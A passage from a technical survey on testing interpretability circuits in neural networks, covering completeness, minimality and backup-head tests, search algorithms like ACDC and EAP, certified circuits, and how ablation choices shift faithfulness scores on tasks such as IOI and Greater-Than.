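Shi and colleagues interpret a failure as evidence that some information relevant to the task survives the circuit's removal, but in this example none does. A researcher could rule out the start year as the source of any dependence by shuffling scores only among prompts with the same start year. For IOI, she could group prompts by their names and sentence pattern, because a model may favour a common name regardless of the sentence. Shi and colleagues shuffle across all prompts, so their results do not distinguish a leftover mechanism from shared difficulty.

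The test can also pass a circuit whose complement still does the task. If a complement had a logit difference of exactly 3 on every IOI prompt, it would do the task perfectly, but its scores would be independent of the model's, so the circuit would pass. The complement's average score would show that it still did the task. The average also gives a different impression of Greater-Than. The complement of Hanna and colleagues' slightly different circuit scored −36.6%, so it was not doing the task, regardless of the p-value.

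### Comparing the damage with random removals

Shi and colleagues also offer a more lenient test, called partial necessity, which requires only that removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random one. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,\,M\setminus C)>F(M,\,M\setminus C^{r})\big)\le q^{*}$$

where $F$ is the distance between the model's scores and those of what remains, so a higher value means more damage, and $C^r$ and $q^*$ have the same meaning as in the sufficiency test. Again, the candidate passes if the data reject the null hypothesis.

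All four circuits from trained models pass when the random circuits have the same size and are drawn from the edges outside the circuit. This is a weak test because it only requires the circuit's edges to matter more than other edges. When the random circuits are drawn from the whole model, the Docstring circuit fails. One likely reason is that its model has only four layers, so a random circuit often includes some edges that the task needs.

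Shi and colleagues then removed larger random circuits, expecting this to do more damage. For IOI and Greater-Than, even removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit being tested. This happened with resample ablation but not with zero ablation.

This result can occur because removing the entire model with resample ablation just means running it on the corrupted prompt, whereas removing only the circuit leaves a mixture of signals from two different prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 on an IOI prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, where the model favours neither name. Removing everything then moves the score by 3.5. If removing only the circuit leaves a mixture that favours "John" and scores −1, the score moves by 4.5. Such a conflict is less likely under zero ablation, because the removed edges carry no signals from another prompt. Shi and colleagues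 attribute the result to artifacts of the dataset and conclude that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with resample ablation. Researchers should at least report whether the score fell to the level of the corrupted prompt or went past it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing components can also give misleading results when other components compensate for the loss. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads in the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then chose the eight heads that had the most direct influence on the output after the knockout and called them backup name mover heads. Before the knockout, four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

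A researcher who removes one component at a time will therefore underestimate how much both groups matter, because the backups replace any name movers that are removed, and removing a backup leaves the name movers working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

This compensation, known as self-repair, also occurs outside IOI. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is ablated, another compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training and that Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers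 showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still changed the output slightly. Ablating a single component therefore usually gives some sign that it matters, but can badly understate how much.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. A backup that does nothing in the intact model can't be distinguished from an irrelevant head until the name movers are removed. Their ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. Adding the heads they found to a circuit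 without backups lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

In the same experiments, a measure close to the one that Wang and colleagues used to pick the eight heads did slightly better, at 97%. This is unsurprising, because the list of "correct" backups came from their procedure, and it means the benchmark partly measures agreement with that earlier method.

Some tasks seem to have no backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, removed the circuit it found and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining graph. In all four models, the new search recovered almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that redundancy could still exist but be spread over many more edges, or appear only with different prompts or a different objective.

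Researchers also disagree about whether backups are really dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components responsible for self-repair are already active in the intact model, where they push against the answer. Ablation weakens the signal they respond to, so they stop pushing, and this looks like help arriving. To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues used four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they set it to a range of levels $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured the contribution of each later component $r$ to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

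$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable IOI heads also had negative slopes.

This is evidence of a gradual response, but it does not rule out backups that switch on. The measurements are averages over many prompts, so backups that switch on at different levels for different prompts could also produce a sloping line. The formula also allows for a component that contributes nothing in the intact model, if $\text{own}_r$ equals $-\gamma_r$.

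The dispute affects what a complete circuit should contain. If the backups already act against the answer, the circuit should include them because they are part of how the model does the task. If they are dormant, it must still include them under Wang and colleagues' criterion, because without them, removing the name movers would harm the circuit more than the model. Niels and Iván describe this as a design decision with arguments on both sides. A researcher could leave out dormant heads when explaining an ordinary run, but not when trying to disable the behaviour.

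### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers who search for a circuit by damaging a working model can easily miss redundant parts. The usual search starts with a clean run and corrupts one signal at a time. Another starts with a corrupted run and restores one clean signal at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. Chen and colleagues describe three ways two components can feed into a third, and what each search would find in each case.

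| Connection | When the receiving component has its effect | Corrupting one input in a clean run | Restoring one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | only if both inputs are intact | large change | little or no change |
| OR | if at least one input is intact | little or no change | large change |
| ADDER | in proportion to the intact inputs | partial change | partial change |

Corrupting therefore finds both inputs of an AND connection but can miss those of an OR connection, and restoring does the reverse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* credits this point to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) and adds that the less suitable search still finds the output component, where the routes meet.

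The search algorithm also affects which inputs to an OR connection the circuit includes. When ACDC corrupts the first input, the output does not change, so ACDC removes that input permanently. The second input is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two routes, determined by the search order. EAP estimates the effect of each input while the other is still intact, so it can miss both and produce a circuit that does not reproduce the model's behavior.

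Chen and colleagues ran both searches on GPT-2 small to sort its edges. They labelled an edge AND if only corrupting found it, OR if only restoring found it, and ADDER if both did. On IOI, the effect of a pair of AND edges on the output, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.50 to 0.04 or less when they ablated either edge. The effect barely changed for OR edges, from 0.28 to 0.27, and roughly halved for ADDER edges, from 0.65 to between 0.32 and 0.36. Some of this agreement is built in, because the labels already reflect how the output responds to changing one edge. A more telling result, which the labelling procedure did not guarantee, is that the OR edges into a component nearly always came from heads with the same function, while the AND edges usually came from heads with different functions.

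Their method for finding more complete circuits combines the two searches. In ACDC, for example, they sum the changes in KL divergence from corrupting an edge and from restoring it, and remove the edge only if the total is below the threshold. This at most doubles the computation. They also applied the idea to EAP and to EdgePruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. The table gives their results after removing IOI circuits of 1,000 edges. Removing a better circuit should leave the model with a higher KL divergence from the original and a lower accuracy.

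| Method | KL divergence: corrupting only | Restoring only | Both | Accuracy: corrupting only | Restoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EdgePruning | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

EAP improves the most, as expected if it had been missing both inputs of OR connections. EdgePruning's gain in KL divergence is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.1. Restoring alone accounts for most of the improvement in all three methods, but its circuits match the model less well because they miss AND connections. The combined circuits match the model about as well as those from corrupting alone.

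The combined circuits are more complete, but not fully complete. After Chen and colleagues removed 5,000 edges, about 15% of the graph, the rest of GPT-2 small still had an accuracy of 9% to 21% on IOI. They also acknowledge that there may be kinds of connection their labels don't cover, such as one that works only when exactly one of its inputs is active.

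## Testing whether every part of the circuit is needed

A circuit can match the model, and its complement can fail at the task, even when some of the circuit's components do nothing useful. Minimality tests are used to find these components. The obvious method is to remove one component at a time and check whether the score changes, but this underrates any component that has a backup.

### Finding conditions under which a head matters

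Wang and colleagues therefore require only that each head matter under some conditions. For every head $v$ in the circuit $C$, there must be a set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ changes the score once $K$ has gone:

$$\text{minimality}(v,K)=\big|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

$F$ is again the average logit difference, and a high score is evidence that the circuit needs $v$. If a circuit includes both mechanisms from the model with two identical ones, removing part of one changes nothing, because the other still works. But if $K$ is the whole of the other mechanism, removing the same part after removing $K$ destroys the behaviour. Every part therefore passes, so a circuit can include the redundant parts that completeness requires and still meet the criterion.

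For example, with all three name mover heads removed, the IOI circuit has a logit difference of 2.11. Wang and colleagues then removed six of the eight backup name movers one after another, and the logit difference fell to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. Each of these six backups therefore matters after the earlier removals.

A full search would take a lot of computation, since each of the 26 heads has about 34 million possible sets $K$. Wang and colleagues usually chose the other heads in the same class, and picked a different set where that gave a low score. A partial search can show that a circuit is minimal, because one suitable set is enough to show that a head matters, but it can't show that a circuit isn't minimal. A head that detects repeated names had the largest score. After the other two heads in its class were removed, removing it lowered the logit difference from 1.90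 to 0.60, a change equal to 37% of the whole model's logit difference. The last two backup heads had the smallest scores, about 1%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their circuit contains no irrelevant heads. Shi and colleagues object that the criterion doesn't define a significant change, and 1% is a low threshold. With 34 million sets to choose from, even an irrelevant head might change the score by 1% in some badly damaged version of the circuit. The score also ignores whether the change is an increase or a decrease. Removing the last of the three name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although a name mover is supposed to increase it.

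### Comparing each edge with edges added at random

The minimality test of Shi and colleagues supplies a standard of comparison. It works on edges, and it removes them one at a time from the otherwise intact circuit. For an edge $e$, the researcher measures the average change in the score $s$ over the prompts:

$$\delta(e,C)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x),y)-s(C_{-e}(x),y)\big|$$

Here $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. The formula takes the absolute change on each prompt before averaging, so an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half still gets a high value.

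Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 for some edge. To judge whether this is small, the researcher would like to know how much the score changes when she removes an edge that the circuit does not need. She doesn't yet know which edges those are, so Shi and colleagues add edges that they assume are useless. They draw a random path through the model from input to output, with at least one edge that is not already in the circuit, and add it to form an "inflated circuit". They then remove one of the new edges at random and measure its $\delta$. Repeating this with new random paths gives the reference distribution, with 10,000 added edges for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 for each of the other circuits.

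The null hypothesis is that the edge under test, $e^*$, matters more than over 90% of the added edges:

$$H_0:\ P\big(\delta(e^*,C)>\delta(e^I,C^I)\big)>q^*,\qquad q^*=0.9$$

where $C^I$ is an inflated circuit and $e^I$ the new edge removed from it. The researcher counts how many added edges the tested edge beats and applies the same binomial comparison as in the sufficiency test, except that a low count now leads to rejection. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the edge is unnecessary.

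Suppose an edge in the IOI circuit has a larger effect than 8,700 of the 10,000 added edges. If the true rate were 90%, the expected count would be 9,000, with a standard deviation of 30. The observed count is ten standard deviations lower, which gives a p-value below $10^{-20}$. The researcher therefore declares the edge unnecessary, even though it has a larger effect than 87% of the added edges.

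Testing many edges at a significance level of 0.05 would label some necessary edges as unnecessary by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of edges tested. In a circuit of 100 edges, an edge counts as unnecessary only if its p-value is below 0.0005. With 10,000 added edges, the correction lowers the cut-off from about 8,950 to about 8,900, so the edge in the example still fails. The whole circuit fails if any edge is found unnecessary.

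With this many added edges, chance has little effect on the result, which depends almost entirely on the quantile. An edge passes if its effect is in roughly the top tenth of the reference distribution, so a useless edge that behaved exactly like the added ones would still have about a 10% chance of passing. The p-value calculation also takes each $\delta$ as exact, although the researcher estimates it from a limited number of prompts.

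Shi and colleagues suggest that their test could also help find circuits. Researchers who use ACDC usually try several thresholds, but they could instead set the threshold at the effect an edge needs to stand out from random edges.

### Whether random paths are a fair comparison

The test depends on the added paths being irrelevant, which could be false if the circuit is incomplete. Some random paths would then pass through parts of the model that contribute to the task, and removing their edges would change the score. Genuine circuit edges would look unnecessary by comparison. Because the cut-off is at the 90th percentile, the problem becomes serious only if perhaps a tenth or more of the added edges matter.

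The comparison can also be too easy to pass. An added path brings clean signals to the components along it, but most of their other inputs still come from the corrupted prompt. A component may not function normally with only one clean input. Removing an edge from the path would then change almost nothing, even if that edge matters in the intact model. If nearly all reference effects are close to zero, any circuit edge with a measurable effect will pass.

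Shi and colleagues report that the reference effects for Docstring were all approximately zero. They say this is why they could remove some of the circuit's edges without harming faithfulness, even though they describe the circuit as minimal. In such a case, passing the test shows that an edge has more effect than a useless one, but the effect may still be too small to matter. A researcher could also require a minimum effect size, for example 1% of the model's score.

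Shi and colleagues leave the rest of the circuit intact when they remove an edge, so an edge that matters only when the name movers fail will look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues deliberately included backup heads in the IOI circuit, which makes it more complete but also more likely to fail this test. This may partly explain why the circuit passes their criterion but fails that of Shi and colleagues. The two criteria also apply to different units, heads and edges respectively, and a circuit may need a head without needing every edge attached to it.

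### How much of the published circuits can go

The Induction circuit and both Tracr circuits pass the edge test, while IOI and Greater-Than fail. The paper contradicts itself about Docstring. Its main text and results table list the circuit as passing, but an appendix names only Induction and Tracr, and reports that fewer than half of Docstring's edges differ significantly from the reference edges. Under the paper's rule, a circuit fails if even one edge doesn't differ significantly, so the main text and the appendix can't both be right. Docstring's result is best treated as unknown until someone reruns the test.

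Shi and colleagues also measured how much of each circuit they could remove. They sorted the edges by $\delta$ and removed them cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. The Greater-Than circuit could lose about 50% of its edges and remain just as faithful, and the IOI circuit could lose about 20% with little effect. These figures are easier to interpret than a pass-or-fail result, and they do not depend on the random paths. They are lower bounds, because removing the edges in a different order might allow more of them to be removed.

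For IOI, faithfulness did not worsen steadily as more edges were removed. Shi and colleagues attribute this to complex mechanisms such as the negative name mover heads. These two heads attend to names much as ordinary name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The logit differences in their minimality experiments show how removing parts that work against the answer can first improve faithfulness and then reduce it.

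| Negative heads removed from the IOI circuit | Logit difference | Distance from the model's 3.56 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2.62 | 0.94 |
| head 10 in layer 11 | 3.13 | 0.43 |
| head 7 in layer 10 | 3.27 | 0.29 |
| both | 4.07 | 0.51 |

Without either head, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. (The 2.62 for the intact circuit conflicts with the 13% gap reported elsewhere in the paper, which implies 3.10. Using 3.10, the distance would still fall and then rise.) The circuit therefore doesn't need the negative heads to get the right answer, but it does need them to reproduce what the model does. Both minimality scores use absolute changes, so a head gets credit whether it raises or lowers the circuit's score.

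### Grades of minimality

A circuit may stay faithful when a group of edges is removed together, even if removing any single edge would make it unfaithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, the weakest of which comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). All four require a rule that classifies every circuit as faithful or not, such as a limit on the circuit's KL divergence from the model.

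Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six nodes compute

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The network combines all six nodes with this operation. Equal terms cancel, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it always outputs $x_2$.

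| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component whose removal breaks it | all six nodes: removing $v_1$ breaks it, but $v_6$ is useless |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$: no single node can go, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
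| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components | $v_1$ |

Shi and colleagues' edge test is closest to the second grade because it removes one edge at a time, but it judges each edge by its effect, not by whether the circuit remains faithful. Most people would expect "nothing unnecessary" to mean subset-minimality, but a circuit can be subset-minimal without being unique, as the last two rows show.

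None of the grades fits the criterion of Wang and colleagues very well. A circuit with two identical mechanisms passes that criterion, but it is not subset-minimal because either mechanism can be removed entirely. The IOI circuit is not subset-minimal either. The simpler version without backup and negative heads matches the model's average score more closely, so any tolerance loose enough to accept the full circuit on that score would accept the simpler one too. A researcher has to decide whether "needed" means needed to match the model's output in an ordinary run, or needed to explain how the model behaves after damage.

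The standard way to shrink a circuit is a greedy search like ACDC's, which tries to remove each component in turn. A single pass guarantees only that the search reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, because a component that was essential early on may become removable later. Repeating the passes until no component can be removed guarantees local minimality. A binary search is much quicker but guarantees only quasi-minimality. It repeatedly halves the range of components in which faithfulness breaks down, until it finds one whose removal breaks the circuit. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the binary search would need about 15 checks of faithfulness, while a single greedy pass would need 32,491 and repeated passes could need up to about 500 million.

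A single greedy pass would be enough for subset-minimality if faithfulness were monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search keeps an edge only if the circuit fails without it. Under monotonicity, removing more components from that failing circuit could not make it faithful, so the edge would still be needed at the end of the search. But ordinary faithfulness scores are not monotonic, as the two versions of the IOI circuit show.

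### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues studied how the difficulty of finding circuits in multi-layer perceptrons grows with the size of the network, treating each neuron as a component. One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input, or to report that none exists. They show that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Other problems in the study belong to a class that researchers believe is harder still.

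Circuit-finding problems remain hard even when the network is shallow. For many of them, accepting an approximate answer doesn't help, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest as the researcher likes. Algorithms that use randomness, or that may fail on a few inputs, face similar limits. Quasi-minimal circuits are among the exceptions, and Adolfi and colleagues recommend them as a more modest goal. Such a circuit contains one neuron known to be essential and possibly many that are useless.

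These results concern the worst case, so the problem may still be tractable for the networks people actually train. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-hard problems. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because too little is known about which networks are easy. They also argue that existing search methods often return unfaithful circuits, which fits the theory, but those failures could have other causes, such as the inaccurate gradient estimates in EAP. Their proofs cover perceptrons, which are part of every transformer, but not whole transformers. No known efficient search guarantees the smallest circuit, so a claim to have found it needs its own proof.

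### Certifying circuits over ranges of values

Most methods check faithfulness on a sample of prompts and one choice of replacement values, so a small change to either might make a minimal circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays faithful over whole ranges. They offer two guarantees:

- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's for every input in a small region around each example, with fixed replacement values for the complement. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the edge effect above.)
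- **Patching robustness:** the same holds for each example itself, whichever values the complement takes, as long as the model could produce those values on some input in a given region.

The proofs use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. Verifiers normally analyse one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. The two halves receive the same input for input robustness and separate inputs for patching robustness, where the model's half supplies the values for the components missing from the circuit. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$.

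When the greedy search uses this check instead of sampling, it permanently removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit is still faithful. The table compares the two versions of the search for input robustness on four sets of images. The components are neurons for the handwritten digits and filters (small pattern detectors) for the other three sets.

| Images | Average size: sampling | Average size: certified | Sampling circuits faithful over the whole range | Average time: certified |
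|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits are faithful over the whole range by construction, so comparing them with the other circuits is more informative. For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held over the whole range. The certified circuits had at most about three more components on average, but they took longer to find. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, while the slowest certified search for patching robustness averaged 90 minutes.

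A certified circuit may still contain unnecessary parts. Verifiers often use approximate bounds to save time, and these can be too loose to prove that a component is safe to remove even when it is, so the search keeps it.

Hadad and colleagues also prove that faithfulness becomes monotonic if a circuit must have both guarantees at once and two conditions hold. The range for the replacement values must include the range for the inputs, and the model must be able to produce, in a single run, any mixture of values from different runs. The greedy search then yields a subset-minimal circuit. The condition on mixtures is hard to meet because later values in a network normally depend on earlier ones.

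To find out how close such a circuit is to the smallest possible one, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the whole model makes it unfaithful. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already defined the same idea for networks of simple threshold neurons and called it a "vital set".

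Suppose the blocking sets found so far are $\{a\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{c,d\}$. The smallest set containing a member of each, called the minimum hitting set, is $\{a,c\}$, so every faithful circuit must have at least two components. If $\{a,c\}$ is itself faithful, it is a smallest possible circuit. If it isn't, the researcher can search for larger blocking sets and try again, which may raise this lower bound.

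Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs the greedy circuit was the same size as the lower bound, so no smaller one existed. In others the hitting set passed the faithfulness check. Finding minimum hitting sets is also NP-complete, but modern solvers can often find them. The number of candidate blocking sets is a bigger obstacle, because GPT-2 small has about 5.7 trillion sets of three edges and each would need a separate proof.

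So far the method has been applied only to small vision networks of the kind used to benchmark verifiers, and the certified circuits averaged between about 5 and 66 components. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain too limited for state-of-the-art models and that transformers are particularly challenging. Language models also raise the question of what to certify. Slightly changing a photograph's pixels gives another photograph, but no name differs from "Mary" by a similarly small amount, so a guarantee over a small region around the IOI prompt would not extend to prompts with other names.

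## How the choice of ablation changes the faithfulness score

To test faithfulness, completeness or minimality, researchers switch off part of the model, and they do this in different ways. Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit with other reasonable settings, some gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

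### Six choices in every ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues define an ablation experiment by six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity (what counts as a node) | heads and MLPs; heads split into query, key and value, with MLPs; heads and single MLP neurons; learned features |
| Component (what the ablation replaces) | nodes; edges; complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | zero; mean; resample; values from a run with random noise added to the input |
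| Token positions | all positions alike; only the positions that the circuit's description picks out |
| Direction | corrupting a clean run; restoring clean signals in a corrupted run |
| Set | the circuit; its complement |

These options allow 384 combinations, although some make little sense. For example, a researcher who restores clean signals has no use for zeros.

Direction and set together determine what a good circuit should do.

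| Starting run | Change | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| clean | ablate the circuit | the model loses the answer |
| clean | ablate the complement | the model keeps the answer |
| corrupted | restore the circuit | the model regains the answer |
| corrupted | restore the complement | the model still lacks the answer |

Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit can produce the answer, but restoring is the less strict test. A restored head sends its clean output to every later component, and those outside the circuit may then contribute to the answer. If the researcher instead ablates every edge in the complement, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit.

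Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven studies and found that no two made all six methodological choices the same way. Four of the studies are the original papers on IOI, Docstring, Greater-Than and ACDC. The other three are Vig and colleagues (2020) on gender bias, Meng and colleagues (2022) on where a model stores facts, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) on how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

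| Study | Granularity | Component | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | heads, neurons | node | resample | all | restore | circuit |
| Stored facts | layers | node | resample | specific | restore | circuit |
| IOI | heads | node | mean | specific | corrupt | complement |
| ACDC | heads, MLPs | edge | resample | all | corrupt | complement |
| Docstring | heads | node | resample | all | restore | circuit |
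| Greater-Than | heads, MLPs | path | resample | all | corrupt | complement |
| Sports | heads, MLPs | path | resample | specific | corrupt | complement |

The table shows the settings that the IOI and Docstring studies used to evaluate their circuits, which differ somewhat from the settings they used to find them. The paper is also inconsistent about the Docstring test, which an appendix describes as ablating the complement. The combination of settings would be unique under either description.

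### Retesting the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges between heads at particular token positions. But they got the 87% figure by ablating whole heads, replacing each head's output with its mean over about seven prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues varied these and other settings.

| Change | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| ablate edges instead of nodes | higher |
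| resample instead of using the mean | lower |
| ablate at every token position instead of following the circuit's description | lower |
| use more prompts to calculate the mean | higher |
| test only prompts that name the right answer second ("When John and Mary...") | higher than for prompts that name it first |
| average the percentages instead of the logit differences | higher |

Ablating edges at the specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. It gave a median score well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit overshoots the full model. This is surprising because ablating nodes keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, including ones that Wang and colleagues did not list, so one might expect the node test to be easier. Some of the unlisted connections may work against the answer, so removing them would make the circuit overshoot.

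*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a difference in the opposite direction. It tested the edges that recurred in circuits from five sets of prompts. Keeping only those edges gave accuracies of 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models, while keeping every outgoing edge of the same nodes gave 0.51 to 0.99. The choice of measure may account for part of the disagreement, since the logit difference recovered can exceed 100% but accuracy cannot. Even so, researchers cannot assume that node tests always err in one direction.

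The results for resampling are consistent with those for the number of prompts in the mean, since resampling is the same as taking a mean over a single prompt. A mean over a few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which may push the model towards wrong answers, and adding prompts averages these traces out. The difference between mean and resample ablation was statistically significant for nodes ($p=0.00001$) but not for edges.

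The faithfulness scores of other circuits also depend on the ablation method. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges in the Docstring circuit, mean ablation gave much better scores than resampling. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions lowered the Docstring score, although it had raised the IOI score. They suggest that the Docstring circuit does significant computation at positions its description leaves out.

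The sports circuit shows why resampling can be so much harsher than mean ablation. With everything mean-ablated, the model chose the right sport out of three about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With everything resampled, it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from another sport and the model gave that athlete's sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but it may still have carried some information about the right athlete, too little to outweigh the wrong answer coming from the complement. The result does not contradict Nanda and colleagues, who were trying to locate factual recall rather than find the whole circuit.

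### Averages and single prompts

A faithfulness percentage also depends on when the researcher takes the average. If $d_C$ is the circuit's logit difference on a prompt and $d_M$ the model's, the two options are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M]}\times 100\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d_C}{d_M}\right]\times 100\%$$

Wang and colleagues used the formula on the left, which averages the logit differences first. An invented example with two prompts shows how much the results can differ.

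| | Model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average of the logit differences | 3.25 | 3.15 | 97% |
| Average of the percentages | | | 190% |

Neither average describes what the circuit does on a typical prompt. Averaging the logit differences first makes the circuit look nearly perfect, even though it is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other. Averaging the percentages makes it look far too strong, because the model had almost no preference on one of the prompts.

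The second formula is also unstable. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score for that prompt is 20,000%. If the model slightly prefers the wrong name and the circuit prefers the right one, the score is negative. A safer summary would be the average absolute difference between $d_C$ and $d_M$, because opposite errors do not cancel in it. In the example, it is 1.1.

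Scores vary as much across real prompts as across the invented ones. With nodes, mean ablation and specified positions held fixed, Miller and colleagues found IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Tiny denominators could easily produce such outliers, but they don't explain the whole spread, since the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The Docstring circuit's probability for the right answer also varied widely.

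Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's faithfulness should vary little across a task, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

The choice of ablation can also change the circuit itself, which makes the change in score matter more. Miller and colleagues show this with X-Proportion, the compiled Tracr model that outputs the share of x's so far. The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, but the only nodes that matter are the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output.

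The disputed edge runs from the input directly to the second head. In the program behind the model, the head uses this edge only to get each token's position in the sequence. If the clean prompt is a, x, b, x and the corrupted prompt is b, b, x, a, the third token changes from "b" to "x" but its position stays the same.

- **Resample ablation** replaces the edge's signal with one that carries the same positions. The output does not change, so the edge does not belong to the circuit.
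- **Zero ablation** deletes the positions too. The output changes, so the edge does belong to the circuit.

Mean ablation could give either result, depending on how the mean is computed. A separate mean for each position would preserve positional information, while a single mean over all positions would erase it.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to compare ACDC with two other search methods. Subnetwork probing learns which nodes it can switch off while keeping the output the same, and head importance scoring estimates each node's importance from gradients. The "true" circuit in the comparison contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it. The methods therefore scored lower for leaving out an edge even when it made no difference under the ablation they used.

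Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the true circuit perfectly, both for this model and for the one that reverses a sequence. A method can therefore score poorly just because the true circuit was defined using a different ablation from the one the method uses.

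The same problem may affect larger benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three kinds of replacement value and always used matched corrupted prompts to measure the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. They also tested how well each version ranked the edges of the IOI circuit they had planted in another model.

| Replacement value used in the search | Distance from GPT-2 small on IOI (0 is best) | Ranking of the planted circuit's edges (1 is best) |
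|---|---|---|
| matched corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| optimised constant | 0.30 | 0.77 |

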